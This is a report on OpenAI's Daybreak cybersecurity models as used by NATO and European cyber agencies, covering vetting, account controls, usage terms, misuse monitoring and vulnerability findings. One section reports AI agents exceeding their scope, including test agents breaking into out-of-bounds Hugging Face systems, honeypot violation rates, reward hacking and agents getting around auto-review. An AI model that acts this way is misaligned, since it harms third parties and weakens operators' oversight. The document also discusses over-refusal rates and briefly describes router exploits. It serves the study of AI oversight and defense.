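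Daybreak Red Team is named after the security term for people who play the attacker in a test. It is easily confused with Daybreak Red, the access tier. Unlike Codex Security, which starts with the code, a penetration test starts with a working system and can expose problems that aren't in the code, such as a server that still has its factory password.

Defense Factory is for investigating and fixing suspected flaws. OpenAI used the name for its internal security work before it launched the product. OpenAI's *Defense Factory* describes a continuous operation in which agents use a company's existing security and engineering tools, investigate flaws in isolated environments and prepare tested fixes. OpenAI assigned more than 250 people to a recent push to find and fix flaws in its own systems, which suggests that the approach still takes a lot of human work.

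OpenAI's *Daybreak* describes a cycle in which these tools are used, from listing an organization's systems to confirming that a fix works. A shared file stores what the agents learn for use in later passes, including how the systems fit together and who is responsible for them. OpenAI says people review important changes and independently verify the fixes. An agency such as the NCIA would need to protect the file carefully, since it could show an intruder where the unresolved weaknesses are.

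Each tool's usefulness will depend on what an agency can let it examine. Open-source code is public, but suppliers of commercial products often keep their code secret. The NCIA buys much of NATO's technology, so a penetration test may be more practical than a code review for many of its systems.

### Which models NATO and the agencies have

By November, Daybreak had at least four current models, and OpenAI was widening access to three of them.

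| Model | Tier | OpenAI's cyber rating | Access in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Blue | High | Available to Blue users |
| GPT-6 Astra | Blue | Critical | Early access, expanding to more organizations and individual researchers |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Red | High | Opening to all Red customers |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Red | Critical | Selected Red customers first, the rest over the following weeks |

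The best evidence about any one participant's access concerns Ukraine. Its reported deal includes GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers through Blue, so the Ukrainian ministry probably has Blue access and may also have Red.

ENISA's access tier is not in the public record. Zorz reports that ENISA and CERT-EU used the Codex security plug-in for their joint review. Reviewing code is ordinary Blue work, so the project did not require Red. ANSSI, CERT Polska and the German agency could be in either tier. In May, OpenAI offered European cyber authorities GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it later listed under Red, so any agency that accepted may have started with the more permissive kind of model.

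OpenAI's wording leaves it unclear whether NATO has Red or Blue. OpenAI says the NCIA provides "advanced cybersecurity models", which resembles its description of Red's "purpose-trained cybersecurity models". But the work OpenAI lists for NATO, such as reviewing software and testing fixes, is close to its list of uses for Blue. OpenAI also writes that NATO's defenders are using "frontier models", which could mean either tier. An organization as large as NATO might well have both, with Red for a few specialists.

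NATO had probably done little with GPT-6 Cyber by 17 November. The model had been out for less than two weeks, so unless NATO had it before the launch, most of a full month's use of up to 300 billion tokens must have come from other models. The Crossed Swords exercise ran from 2 to 6 November, according to Fox and Lion, and GPT-6 Cyber came out on the fourth day of the exercise. NATO could have been among the first customers to get the model, but neither the post's wording nor Tucker's "most advanced" headline establishes that.

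If NATO has only Blue, but its access includes Astra, it may have nearly the same capability as it would with GPT-6 Cyber. Irregular found the two models broadly comparable, so the bigger difference may be in which requests they refuse. GPT-5.6 Sol's 2.0% completion rate under Blue is a poor guide to Astra's, because OpenAI says Astra, the newer model, is better at avoiding unnecessary refusals of harmless requests. But that claim covers requests of all kinds, so it is little indication of whether Astra would help an NCIA team run a penetration test on a live NATO network.

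## How defenders are vetted

OpenAI publishes its vetting rules on its help pages, but it wrote most of them for companies. It hasn't said how it vetted the NCIA or the other public bodies named in its November post. Even so, the published rules show roughly what vetting such a body would go through.

Suppose Inês, an analyst at a national cyber agency, wants a model to help her check whether a patch for the agency's web servers works. Her agency has no Daybreak access yet, so it has to apply.

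### From application to first request

Inês can start the application herself, but an administrator of the agency's OpenAI account must approve and submit it. OpenAI says that during the review it may ask about the agency, its cybersecurity skills, the defensive work it plans to do, and the workspace (the shared account) it will use. OpenAI may also ask for information that helps verify the agency's identity. It listed the same questions in June 2026, when it offered older models.

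According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, Persona, an identity-checking company, next emails the agency's contact, asking them to complete a "Know Your Business" check. Banks use similar checks to confirm that a company exists and find out who controls it. OpenAI itself then checks whether the applicant is eligible and suitable.

OpenAI decides what access to give based on identity and trust, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last factor should favor a national agency, whose findings can protect many organizations, over a company that only protects its own website. OpenAI doesn't publish how it weighs these factors.

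OpenAI says a contract or purchase doesn't guarantee access, and customers who use the models through Amazon's cloud service still need OpenAI's approval.

The agency may get Daybreak Blue, Daybreak Red or both. Red approval makes the agency eligible for GPT-5.6-Cyber. GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval, and OpenAI also verifies the agency's security setup before anyone can use it.

After approval, the new access stays off until the workspace owner turns it on for Inês's role. Inês then has to turn on Daybreak in Codex before she sends a request. OpenAI also tells the agency to name who will run the first job and who will review it.

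As a first test, OpenAI suggests asking for a working exploit for a known flaw in React Server Components, which many websites use, and running it only on a local practice system. The request is a good test because ordinary access usually doesn't allow it. In examples OpenAI published in May, GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards blocked or declined the same request, while GPT-5.5 with trusted access wrote and tested the exploit. If the model refuses Inês, the agency may have made a setup mistake, or she may have reached a limit that still applies after approval.

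With Blue, Inês would get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose model, but OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the customer has Red. An agency with only Blue can therefore use Astra, but its cybersecurity requests would face the same safeguards as those of a customer with neither Blue nor Red.

### Approving the agency and approving its staff

OpenAI approves the agency, which chooses its own users. OpenAI says an organization's application may replace identity checks on individual users. Inês might therefore never have to prove her identity to OpenAI.

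This is probably reasonable for a national cyber agency, which is likely to have investigated Inês's background more thoroughly than an online identity check could. But it means OpenAI relies on the agency to choose suitable people and to remove Inês's access if she changes jobs. The agency's responsibility has also grown. In June, OpenAI told organizations that wanted to give only certain staff access to arrange it with their OpenAI contact. By November, a workspace owner could do this by assigning roles.

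How much OpenAI learns about the staff depends partly on how they connect. According to its onboarding guide, the agency's confirmation should identify who can use the models, so OpenAI may have a list of names or groups. If Inês signs in to Codex through ChatGPT, her requests come from her own account. The agency can also connect its own software through OpenAI's API, using a secret key that belongs to a project. Several colleagues and programs might share that key, so OpenAI could tell which project a request came from but not necessarily who sent it.

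The division of responsibility is harder to apply to NATO. OpenAI limits Daybreak to an organization's approved internal users and says customers may not extend it to "third-party customers" or "external users". But the NCIA supplies the models to other parts of NATO. OpenAI could treat all of NATO as one organization, approve each body separately or give the NCIA special terms. It hasn't said which, so it is unclear whether the NCIA alone decides who at a NATO command gets access. The same uncertainty applies to Ukraine's ministry if it shares its access with other bodies.

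Inês could also apply as an individual, but individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI would check her identity, and she would need to be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan and use a hardware security key. She would probably have to use a private account, because the security settings OpenAI requires of individuals aren't available on employer-managed accounts. Her agency would have no control over that account, which is a good reason for it to insist on the organizational route.

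### Account controls and the threats they answer

In August, OpenAI said it controls access through identity verification, account security, monitoring, approved-use restrictions and legal attestations. The account rules depend on the type of customer.

| Control | Who it applies to | Main threat |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant login with a hardware key | Individual accounts | A fake login page that captures a password |
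| Single sign-on with multi-factor authentication | Organizations with Red | A stolen password, or an account that a former employee can still use |
| Approved network addresses | Organizations that use GPT-6 Cyber through the API | A stolen API key |
| Legal attestations | Daybreak customers | A user who knowingly exceeds their permission |

Phishing usually works by sending someone to a fake login page. If they type in their password and a code from their phone, the attacker can quickly enter both on the real page. A hardware security key, a small device that plugs into a computer or connects wirelessly, prevents this because its response works only for the website where the user registered it.

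OpenAI introduced its login rules in stages. In May, it said individuals with access to its most capable and permissive cyber models would need Advanced Account Security, its strictest login setting, from 1 June. In August, it said all individual Daybreak accounts would need hardware keys from 1 September. The current rules gave existing users until 1 October to comply or lose access.

The key has to be a physical device that stores its secret internally, so a passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. OpenAI also turns off passwords and sign-in codes sent by email or text message. This blocks the easier ways to break into an account, but it also makes a lost account harder to recover. Someone who loses every sign-in method can use a saved recovery key and then wait 48 hours. Without a recovery key, they may lose the account permanently. OpenAI's support staff can't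 bypass these rules, so an attacker can't persuade them to.

OpenAI has different rules for organizations, which must enforce single sign-on wherever they use Red. With single sign-on, Inês logs in through her agency's own identity system, and OpenAI accepts that system's confirmation of who she is. When she leaves, the agency can close one account instead of tracking down every service she used. According to the software directory TrustList, citing OpenAI's access guide, organizations must also enforce multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

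A code from a phone counts as a second proof of identity, but a fake login page can capture it. In May, OpenAI addressed this weakness by letting organizations formally attest that their single sign-on was phishing-resistant, which meant taking their word for it. The November onboarding guide requires single sign-on for Red but doesn't repeat the phishing-resistance condition, though a careful agency would still use hardware keys.

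An API key needs different protection because a program can't tap a security key each time it sends a request. Anyone who copies the API key could try to use it from their own computer. By default, OpenAI therefore accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from approved network addresses. This would block a thief in another country but might not stop an intruder who already controls a computer inside the agency.

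Legal attestations make it harder for a user to claim later that they misunderstood the rules, and they give OpenAI clear grounds for ending access, though they don't physically prevent misuse. OpenAI says customers must also agree to a policy that prohibits harmful activity "in excess of granted authorization". Such promises may be harder to enforce in court against states and international organizations, which often have some legal immunity, than against companies, so losing access may be the more realistic penalty.

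### A separate route for governments

In April, governments went through the same vetting process as companies, according to Axios' source, but that may have changed. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies* reported that at the end of that month, OpenAI promised to extend Trusted Access for Cyber to governments "at every level", covering federal, state and local defenders.

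OpenAI then made entry much easier for American public bodies. Its *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), published on 10 September, says that "every verified government entity" will be approved for Blue at half the standard commercial price. The offer covers federal, state, local and tribal governments. To approve an applicant under this offer, OpenAI mainly has to confirm that it is a government body. These bodies can also request Red, at full price and without a promise of approval.

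Allied governments have no equivalent public promise. On 21 November, four days after the NATO post, OpenAI's help page still listed application routes only for individuals and organizations. By 30 November, OpenAI had added a separate application link for governments.

The new link is the clearest public sign that the process has changed since Axios' report, although OpenAI may have had a government form before the help page linked to one. The page gives no separate criteria for governments, so their checks could be much the same as those for other applicants. It also doesn't mention NATO or other international organizations. The NCIA and ENISA aren't national governments, and both were using the models before the link appeared, so they must have gotten access another way, perhaps through the ordinary route for organizations or through direct talks with OpenAI.

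OpenAI seems likely to have held direct talks with Ukraine, since it announced its offer to the country together with a Ukrainian diplomat. The ministry may still have gone through the standard checks before its staff could log in.

Being a government doesn't ensure access either. OpenAI says Daybreak isn't available in every region, without listing the regions where it is.

### What vetting cannot prevent

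OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk "from misuse or misalignment". Vetting users only partly addresses misuse, and it doesn't address misalignment, which here means a model doing something its user didn't intend.

The login rules most directly address stolen accounts. They make it much harder for an attacker to log in as Inês, but they help less if the attacker takes over her computer after she has logged in, because the attacker could then send requests through her open session. OpenAI's main remaining defense is to notice unusual requests, though the agency might notice the break-in first.

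If Inês herself decides to attack someone, she can use her own access, because she has already passed every check. The agency can reduce this risk by giving access only to staff who need it and having a colleague review important work, as OpenAI recommends. OpenAI also relies on legal promises and monitoring, but it has little way of knowing what a national agency has authorized its staff to do, especially when the work is secret.

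OpenAI can also approve the wrong applicant. A business check can catch a company that doesn't exist, but a real state body may leave some of its purposes off the form. Some governments put cyber defense and foreign intelligence in the same agency, which could describe its defensive work truthfully and omit its intelligence work. To reduce the risk, OpenAI requires further approval for its more powerful models, which limits the access that one mistaken decision can grant, and withdraws access when it finds a problem.

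OpenAI says it has already corrected a technical issue in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts, calling the problem "our error". Those users had to apply again under the current rules, with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI doesn't say in the notice what the fault was, how many accounts it affected or whether anyone had misused one.

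## What approved users may do and how OpenAI watches them

After approval, an agency decides which systems its staff should test. OpenAI sets limits on that work and monitors how customers use the models, but it can rarely tell whether a server's owner agreed to a test.

### The published conditions

OpenAI set out the main conditions on its help page for Trusted Access for Cyber, the vetting and access rules behind Daybreak. In the June 2026 version, it limited users to lawful security work on systems and data "that you own, operate, or are explicitly authorized to test or analyze". OpenAI has since added conditions in other documents.

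| Condition | Published | Effect on a public agency |
|---|---|---|
| Work must be lawful and within the authorized scope | June 2026 | The agency needs permission to test anyone else's systems |
| Users must agree to the Cyber Abuse Policy | June 2026 | Going beyond a permission counts as abuse |
| Only approved internal users may have access | June 2026 | The agency can't lend its access to, say, a power company |
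| Customers accept monitoring and make legal attestations | August 2026 | OpenAI can act on signs of misuse |
| GPT-6 Cyber customers with zero data retention must accept an extra automated check | November 2026 | OpenAI can detect some misuse without storing prompts |

OpenAI has since revised the help page to cover Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, so some of the June wording may have changed. According to PyTorchKR's *OpenAI, 승인된 보안 조직 전용 GPT-6 Cyber 출시* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, the November page divides the work between these two tiers much as the June page divided it between GPT-5.5 with trusted access and GPT-5.5-Cyber.

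The Cyber Abuse Policy bans using OpenAI's services to compromise the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information system. This covers tampering with data, reading secrets and knocking a service offline. The policy also bans dual-use work by anyone who has malicious intent, lacks permission or exceeds it.

The NCIA should easily meet the scope rule on NATO's networks, because the rule covers systems that a user operates as well as those it owns. Agencies that study other people's products have to be more careful. CERT Polska can buy a router and test it in a laboratory, but it needs a Warsaw accountant's permission to test the same model in the accountant's office.

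### Whether other NATO bodies are internal users

In June, OpenAI's rule on internal users also barred customers from reselling their access or building it into services for outsiders. The NCIA supplies other parts of NATO, and if OpenAI regards those as separate organizations, the agency comes close to doing what the rule barred.

The case for calling them internal is fairly strong. NATO's political headquarters and its agencies share one legal personality under a 1951 treaty, so the NCIA supplying an office in Brussels resembles a company's IT department supplying its accountants. The rule also seems to be aimed at customers who would give restricted models to people OpenAI knows nothing about, which is hardly the case here, since OpenAI announced that the NCIA provides the models to NATO's core institutions.

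Internal users are harder to identify at the military commands. A separate 1952 protocol gives each supreme headquarters its own legal capacity, and many of the staff are national officers on loan for a few years. NATO also uses contractors, who may work in its offices but be employed by private companies. OpenAI's June page doesn't define an internal user, so it is unclear whether any of these people qualify.

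OpenAI makes exceptions to the rule through its partner program, which lets approved security companies use the models in their products, managed services and work for customers. The NCIA does much the same job for NATO as a managed service provider does for its clients, so OpenAI could have given it similar permission. No public NATO-specific terms show whether it did.

Whether NATO is one customer or several affects who is responsible when something goes wrong. If NATO is a single customer, the NCIA can probably grant access to a command on its own authority, but a violation by that command could put all of NATO's access at risk. If each NATO body is a separate customer, OpenAI has to approve each one and can cut off one without affecting the rest.

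The rule also limits Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation. Under the June terms, the ministry could use the models to find flaws in software that power companies rely on, but it couldn't give those companies' engineers access without OpenAI's agreement.

### Whether a government could attack an adversary

In June, OpenAI listed the permitted kinds of work as software security, defensive operations and "authorized offensive testing." The last category includes penetration testing, exploit development and red teaming. Testers use an attacker's methods, but the system's owner has agreed to the attack and gets a list of weaknesses to fix. A training exercise such as Crossed Swords can fit this category if the targets are practice systems and the organizers have approved the attacks.

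A state that attacks an adversary has no such agreement. Suppose a defense ministry orders its cyber unit to shut down a hostile intelligence service's server. The most natural reading of the June terms is that they forbid this, even if the order is lawful at home and the unit calls its work authorized. OpenAI describes trusted access as being for "authorized defensive cybersecurity work" on systems that the user may test or analyze, and shutting down another state's server is neither testing nor analysis.

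A government lawyer could still argue that the rules allow the operation. OpenAI doesn't specify who has to give the "proper authorization" that its Cyber Abuse Policy requires, so a government might claim that its own law is enough. It might also call the operation defensive if the server had been attacking its hospitals. Police forces already disable criminals' servers under court orders, and few people would call that malicious.

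The terms may also vary by customer. In June, OpenAI said it would confirm "any applicable terms" when it approved a request for GPT-5.5-Cyber, and its Pentagon agreement shows that it negotiates special conditions with governments. No public NATO-specific terms permit operations against an adversary or expressly rule them out. OpenAI has been clearer about Ukraine, where it said the purpose was "the cyber defense of civilian infrastructure".

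The question may seldom arise for NATO itself, because the alliance describes its role in cyberspace as defensive and its members agreed in 2018 that any national cyber operations in support of a NATO mission would be voluntary contributions. The question is more pressing for national agencies, particularly in countries where one organization handles both cyber defense and foreign intelligence.

OpenAI can't count on GPT-6 Cyber to refuse harmful requests. PyTorchKR describes RemoteExploitBench, a test in a controlled environment where a model tries to break into applications with known flaws over a network. GPT-6 Astra refused every task, even in a setting that reduces its refusals, while GPT-6 Cyber completed 94.7% of them. Penetration testers need this ability, but an offensive operation often starts with the same kind of break-in, and the request to the model could be identical.

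### How OpenAI looks for misuse

The same request can be legitimate or malicious, so OpenAI looks for patterns across many requests. Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* reports that the company uses automated systems and human reviewers, and concentrates on how malicious users behave over time. For example, several hundred requests aimed at banks in different countries would be harder to explain than one request to test a login page.

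To find such patterns, someone has to keep earlier requests, and many customers don't want OpenAI to do that. OpenAI offers some of them zero data retention, meaning it doesn't keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. In June, OpenAI said that trusted access didn't include this by default and that customers who wanted it should discuss it separately. It gave no reason, but the likely one is that Daybreak removes some of the blocks that would otherwise stop a harmful request, so OpenAI has more need to notice misuse afterward.

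Zero data retention also depends on how a customer connects. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* says the company offers it to qualifying organizations that use its API, so an agency whose staff use Codex through ChatGPT may need a different arrangement.

In August 2026, OpenAI previewed a compromise called Private Safety Processing. It explained in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing checks for these customers examined each interaction separately. Such checks can miss a user who keeps probing the safeguards or spreads an attack over several accounts. They can also miss an agent that carries on after its user has told it to stop. The new system works in four steps:

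1. The customer keeps its prompts and the model's responses in storage that it controls. OpenAI was also developing an option to store them itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.
2. Automated systems examine related interactions together.
3. If they detect a likely problem, OpenAI learns the type of activity and its severity but doesn't see the text. The customer gets the full alert.
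4. OpenAI decides whether to act. A customer that wants to appeal can choose to show OpenAI the relevant material.

OpenAI planned to start rolling the system out in September. By November, GPT-6 Cyber customers with zero data retention had to turn it on to use the model through the API, according to PyTorchKR. These customers can still keep their prompts from OpenAI's staff, but automated checks compare their requests with one another.

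Anthropic has taken a simpler approach. It requires business customers who use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to let it keep their data for 30 days, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). That gives Anthropic more evidence to examine when something looks wrong, but a cyber agency has to trust the company with a month of prompts.

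### What a stored prompt could reveal

Inês, the analyst who wants to check whether a patch works, might send the model the server's software version, part of its configuration and the input that used to break it. If the patch doesn't work, anyone who reads her conversation could learn how to break into her agency. Over several months, her team's prompts could add up to a list of the agency's weaknesses, including some that nobody has fixed.

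If OpenAI keeps those prompts, an intruder could steal them, or a US court could order the company to hand them over. OpenAI encrypts the business data it stores and lets customers control the keys, which makes a stolen copy less useful. Zero data retention gives stronger protection because OpenAI keeps no copy once the model has answered. The prompts still have to pass through OpenAI's systems to be answered, though.

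The customer controls the stored record that Private Safety Processing requires. An agency that stores the record itself has to protect it as carefully as the systems the record describes. OpenAI would learn fairly little from the alerts. For example, a series of severe alerts about exploit development at the NCIA might show that its staff were writing exploits, but not which servers had the flaws.

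If OpenAI suspended an account over legitimate work, the agency might have to choose between showing OpenAI an unpatched flaw as part of an appeal and losing the model for a while. A large agency could prepare for this by agreeing in advance what it would share, and with whom.

Neither OpenAI nor NATO has said which retention settings NATO uses. The published token count doesn't show that OpenAI reads or keeps NATO's prompts, because a company can count tokens for billing without storing the text. Keeping the models off classified networks, as in the talks Techzine covered in March, would reduce the risk but not remove it, because intruders commonly start with email and remote-access systems, which are often unclassified.

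### When the model exceeds its scope

The model may break the rules even when the user follows them. An agent that can't break into its assigned target may attack an easier one nearby instead. In July 2026, OpenAI's own test agents broke into Hugging Face, which was out of bounds, though OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber wasn't involved.

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the limits a researcher sets and to report its results accurately. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance* that OpenAI also tried to make the model less prone to "reward hacking". Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the trainers didn't intend, such as breaking into the computer that holds the answers.

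OpenAI measured the result with a test called ExploitGym Honeypot. According to Riley, the model works on a hard task in an environment where OpenAI has deliberately left supporting services weak, which makes them easier targets. A run counts as a violation if the model attacks any of those services.

| Model | Runs with a violation | Equivalent in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 5.51% | 551 |
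| GPT-6 Cyber | 0.07% | 7 |
| GPT-6 Cyber with safety instructions | 0% | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 0 |

The first two rates come from runs without the safety instructions that OpenAI gives the model in normal use. PyTorchKR, which compared the launch announcement with the system card, gives the same figures for both models.

GPT-6 Cyber clearly did much better than GPT-5.6-Cyber, but its rate may be based on very few failures. A single violation in about 1,400 runs would give 0.07%, and a second would double it. A model with no violations in 1,400 runs could still have a true failure rate of about 0.2%, by a common statistical rule of thumb. Unless OpenAI did many more than 1,400 runs, the test can't show whether Astra is safer than GPT-6 Cyber, or how much the safety instructions help.

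The meaning of Astra's zero on the honeypot test also depends on whether it attempted the assignments, since a model that declines an assignment is unlikely to attack the services around it. On the ordinary version of ExploitGym, Astra scored 0% with its standard safeguards and 42.4% with reduced refusals. If OpenAI ran the honeypot test with reduced refusals, Astra's zero would suggest that GPT-6 Cyber gets most of its restraint from Astra, the model it builds on.

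The test covers only one kind of failure. A model could attack the right server and still crash it, or copy patient records when the tester only needed proof that the model could reach them. OpenAI also designed the test, and a version of it appears in the Astra system card that OpenAI published on 3 September, two months before it released GPT-6 Cyber. So the company knew about this type of failure early enough to train against it. The model may do less well in situations OpenAI didn't anticipate.

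Even a low violation rate can lead to regular violations if an agency uses many agents. With 1,000 runs a day under conditions like those in the test, GPT-6 Cyber would commit about five violations a week, compared with about 385 for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Most real assignments probably present fewer opportunities for violations, but many networks have a forgotten server that is easy to break into.

### Isolation, action review and human oversight

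In August, OpenAI advised Daybreak customers to set up their work so that a model's mistake does little damage. The advice starts with using a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to sensitive live systems or the open internet. OpenAI also told customers to test the sandbox regularly, because otherwise they might discover a gap only when an agent gets through it.

The next step is to state which systems the agent may use and what actions it may take, and to enforce those limits with permission settings in Codex. Inês could let her agent contact only a practice copy of the web server. If the agent tried to reach the agency's mail server, the settings should block it.

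For tasks that require an agent to act outside its sandbox, OpenAI recommends that Codex users switch from full-access mode to auto-review, which automatically checks such actions before they happen. Auto-review can block actions that carry a significant risk of destruction, and organizations can adapt the review policy to their own work. OpenAI has changed the app's default settings to encourage customers to use auto-review.

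Auto-review can make mistakes too, and an agent might try to get around it. The Astra system card includes separate tests of whether the model respects auto-review and warnings. For riskier work, OpenAI recommends more monitoring and human oversight.

This advice is easiest to follow when an agency reviews code or checks a patch, because it can do both on a copy. A penetration test of a live NATO network is harder to isolate, since it has to show how the real system responds. The NCIA would have to rely more on narrow permissions and on staff who can stop the agent quickly. A person approving thousands of small steps would probably stop reading them carefully, so it makes more sense to save human approval for actions that could interrupt a service or expose data.

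OpenAI presented these measures as good practice. In August, it was "strongly encouraging" Codex users to switch to auto-review but did not require this for access.

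## What NATO and the agencies have done with the models

OpenAI's main evidence of NATO's work is the amount of text the models processed. Its evidence for the European agencies is a list of vulnerabilities that the agencies found and manufacturers fixed. The Polish case is the best documented because CERT Polska published its own account about two months before OpenAI's post.

### 300 billion tokens a month

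NATO's peak use of 300 billion tokens comes to about 10 billion a day over a 30-day month, or 116,000 a second. OpenAI calls them "raw" tokens, which probably means it counts text again each time a model rereads it.

Rereading can account for most of the total. Suppose an agent starts with 50,000 tokens of code and works through 200 steps, each adding 1,000 tokens of notes and test results. By the end, it has only 250,000 tokens of distinct text, but if it rereads everything at every step, it processes about 30 million. Ten billion tokens a day would then cover roughly 330 such tasks, which a dozen people could easily start. The same total could come from 10,000 employees using a million tokens each.

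The token total is an equally poor guide to results. An agent that follows a false lead may use as many tokens as one that finds a serious flaw. NATO's total could fall as its staff improve, because an experienced analyst might give the agent only the relevant part of a program. OpenAI describes the work as NATO's "early use" of its tools, and new users often try many things they later drop. Neither Zorz nor Fox and Lion mentions a vulnerability that NATO found or fixed with the models.

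The table gives a rough estimate of cost, based on the total and list prices of $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens.

| Share of input and output | Input cost | Output cost | Monthly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% input, 1% output | $5.9 million | $0.3 million | $6.2 million |
| 95% input, 5% output | $5.7 million | $1.5 million | $7.2 million |
| 80% input, 20% output | $4.8 million | $6.0 million | $10.8 million |

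The middle row is a reasonable guess for agents that read far more than they write. However, AI companies usually discount cached input, which is text the model has processed recently. If 90% of the input in the middle row were cached and cost a tenth of the normal price, the bill would fall from $7.2 million to about $2.6 million.

NATO's actual bill could be well outside this range, since its model, its split between input and output, and its price are all unknown.

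Even so, the estimate helps explain why the NCIA's general manager talked about token consumption and costs. A full year at the peak rate of $7.2 million a month would cost about $86 million. InternetUA's *НАТО залучає компанії OpenAI та Microsoft на тлі кіберзагроз* (2026) quotes a senior NATO official as saying that the alliance's annual spending on cyber defense had grown from tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. InternetUA took this from other news outlets, so it is only a rough guide. If it is right, heavy use at list prices could take up a noticeable part of the budget, but a single busy month with cached input would hardly matter.

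### The Crossed Swords exercise

More is publicly known about how people used Daybreak at Crossed Swords, an exercise the CCDCOE ran in Tallinn from 2 to 6 November 2026. Crossed Swords mainly trains the attacking side. Participants practice breaking into systems, investigating what they find there and directing an operation. In Locked Shields, the center's best-known exercise, national teams instead defend practice networks from a simulated attack.

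Fox and Lion report that participants used Daybreak to build, deploy and evaluate AI agents for cyber operations. Tucker adds that OpenAI helped them, which could mean anything from having engineers on site to providing technical support beforehand.

In this setting, a team usually builds an agent from an existing model rather than training a new one. The team connects the model to tools such as a network scanner and writes instructions about its target and limits. It then runs the agent on a practice network and checks how far it got and whether it stayed within those limits. Building an agent teaches people more than watching a demonstration would, because they have to decide for themselves what the agent may do without approval.

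Zorz reports an emphasis on human oversight, as does Fox and Lion, but neither explains how the instructors taught it. They might have had a person approve each attack, or let the agents run while someone watched and stopped them if necessary. These take quite different skills, because approving an attack requires understanding it before it happens, while watching requires noticing a mistake quickly, perhaps among hundreds of harmless actions.

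Neither outlet reports results from the exercise. The participants evaluated their agents, so someone presumably knows how often the agents reached their targets and how often a person had to step in. Those figures would be much better evidence of the models' usefulness to NATO than the token count. They could still overstate how well the agents would do on real networks, because organizers build practice networks that trainees can break into within a few days.

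### The ENISA and CERT-EU review

The European agencies used the models on software already in use. Attackers most often get into EU institutions by exploiting vulnerabilities, according to CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery*, so finding the flaws first could prevent many break-ins. CERT-EU also argues that AI tools now find and exploit flaws too quickly for the traditional patch cycle, in which a supplier writes a fix and customers install it when convenient.

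In November 2026, ENISA and CERT-EU reported on a review of 27 software projects. They used several frontier models, including OpenAI's, and tools such as the Codex security plug-in. Fox and Lion, citing the news site The Defiant, say the review covered source code, not live applications.

The agencies' main result is that the maintainers, the people responsible for each project's code, confirmed 95% of the 88 potential issues they assessed (about 84) as real.

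That is a good result, partly because false reports waste the time of open-source maintainers, who are often volunteers and can spend hours investigating each report. In July, ENISA (2026) listed concerns raised by the people it consulted, including the need to avoid overloading these maintainers with vulnerability reports. At a 95% confirmation rate, maintainers have to read 88 reports to find 84 real issues. If only 20% of the reports were correct, they would have to read 420.

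The review pooled several companies' models, so OpenAI's own rate could be higher or lower than 95%. For example, if its models had produced 30 of the 88 issues, its rate could range from 87%, if all four unconfirmed issues were among them, to 100%, if none were. People may also have removed weak reports before the maintainers saw them, in which case the high rate is partly due to their screening.

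The rate also covers only the issues that maintainers had assessed, and Zorz doesn't say how many others were waiting. If there had been 200 reports, with 112 unassessed, the final rate could be anywhere from 42% to 98%. Maintainers may well assess the clearest reports first, which would make the early rate higher than the final one.

The 95% confirmation rate also doesn't show what share of all the flaws the models found. The rate would be the same whether the 27 projects contained 100 flaws or 1,000. The agencies could have estimated the share missed by running the models on older versions of the software and counting how many of the flaws discovered since then the models caught. That test would still leave out flaws that nobody has found yet, and the models might catch some known flaws only because their training data described them.

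Another limit of reviewing source code is that a maintainer can confirm a flaw that no attacker could reach in practice. For instance, a flaw in a feature for importing old files is harmless on a server where the administrator has turned that feature off. Testing the live application would show which flaws expose an institution, but it could also interrupt the service.

OpenAI also credits its models for four vulnerabilities that ENISA found in software used across EU institutions. Fixes are available for all four. Zorz reports them separately from the joint review, as do Fox and Lion, but they don't say whether these flaws are among the 84 confirmed issues, so adding the two numbers could count some flaws twice. The four are presumably not the ones that maintainers left unconfirmed, since suppliers don't normally fix flaws they haven't accepted as real.

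These four are in one way better evidence about OpenAI's models than the 95%, because they exclude results from other companies' models. But four is a small number, and neither news account names the products or says how serious the flaws were. It is also unclear how many EU institutions have installed the fixes.

### CERT Polska and the MikroTik routers

CERT Polska's work is much easier to examine. MikroTik, a Latvian company, makes routers and other network equipment that run its RouterOS operating system. A router connects a local network to the internet, so an attacker who controls it may be able to redirect traffic or reach the computers behind it.

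CERT Polska had access to OpenAI's cyber models from July 2026, according to *OpenAI and NASK Sign AI Safety Partnership* (Mills, 2026). In September, CERT Polska announced six vulnerabilities in RouterOS. The table covers the four with the most public detail. Severity is on a standard scale from 0 to 10, where 9 and above is critical.

| Vulnerability | What it let an attacker do | Severity | Used in the known attacks |
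|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-67276 | Log in as an existing user with a forged key | 9.2 | No |
| CVE-2026-67277 | Read parts of the router's memory or crash it | 8.8 | No |
| CVE-2026-67279 | Skip the rest of an unfinished login | Not in the warning | Yes |
| CVE-2026-86060 | Gain full control through a specially written username | 9.2 | Yes |

The last two are dangerous when combined. Administrators often manage routers through SSH, a standard way to control a computer over an encrypted connection. SSH encrypts the connection, then checks who the user is, and only then accepts commands. The Hacker News' *MikroTrick Chain Let Attackers Take Over MikroTik Routers Without a Password* (2026) explains how both flaws broke this order.

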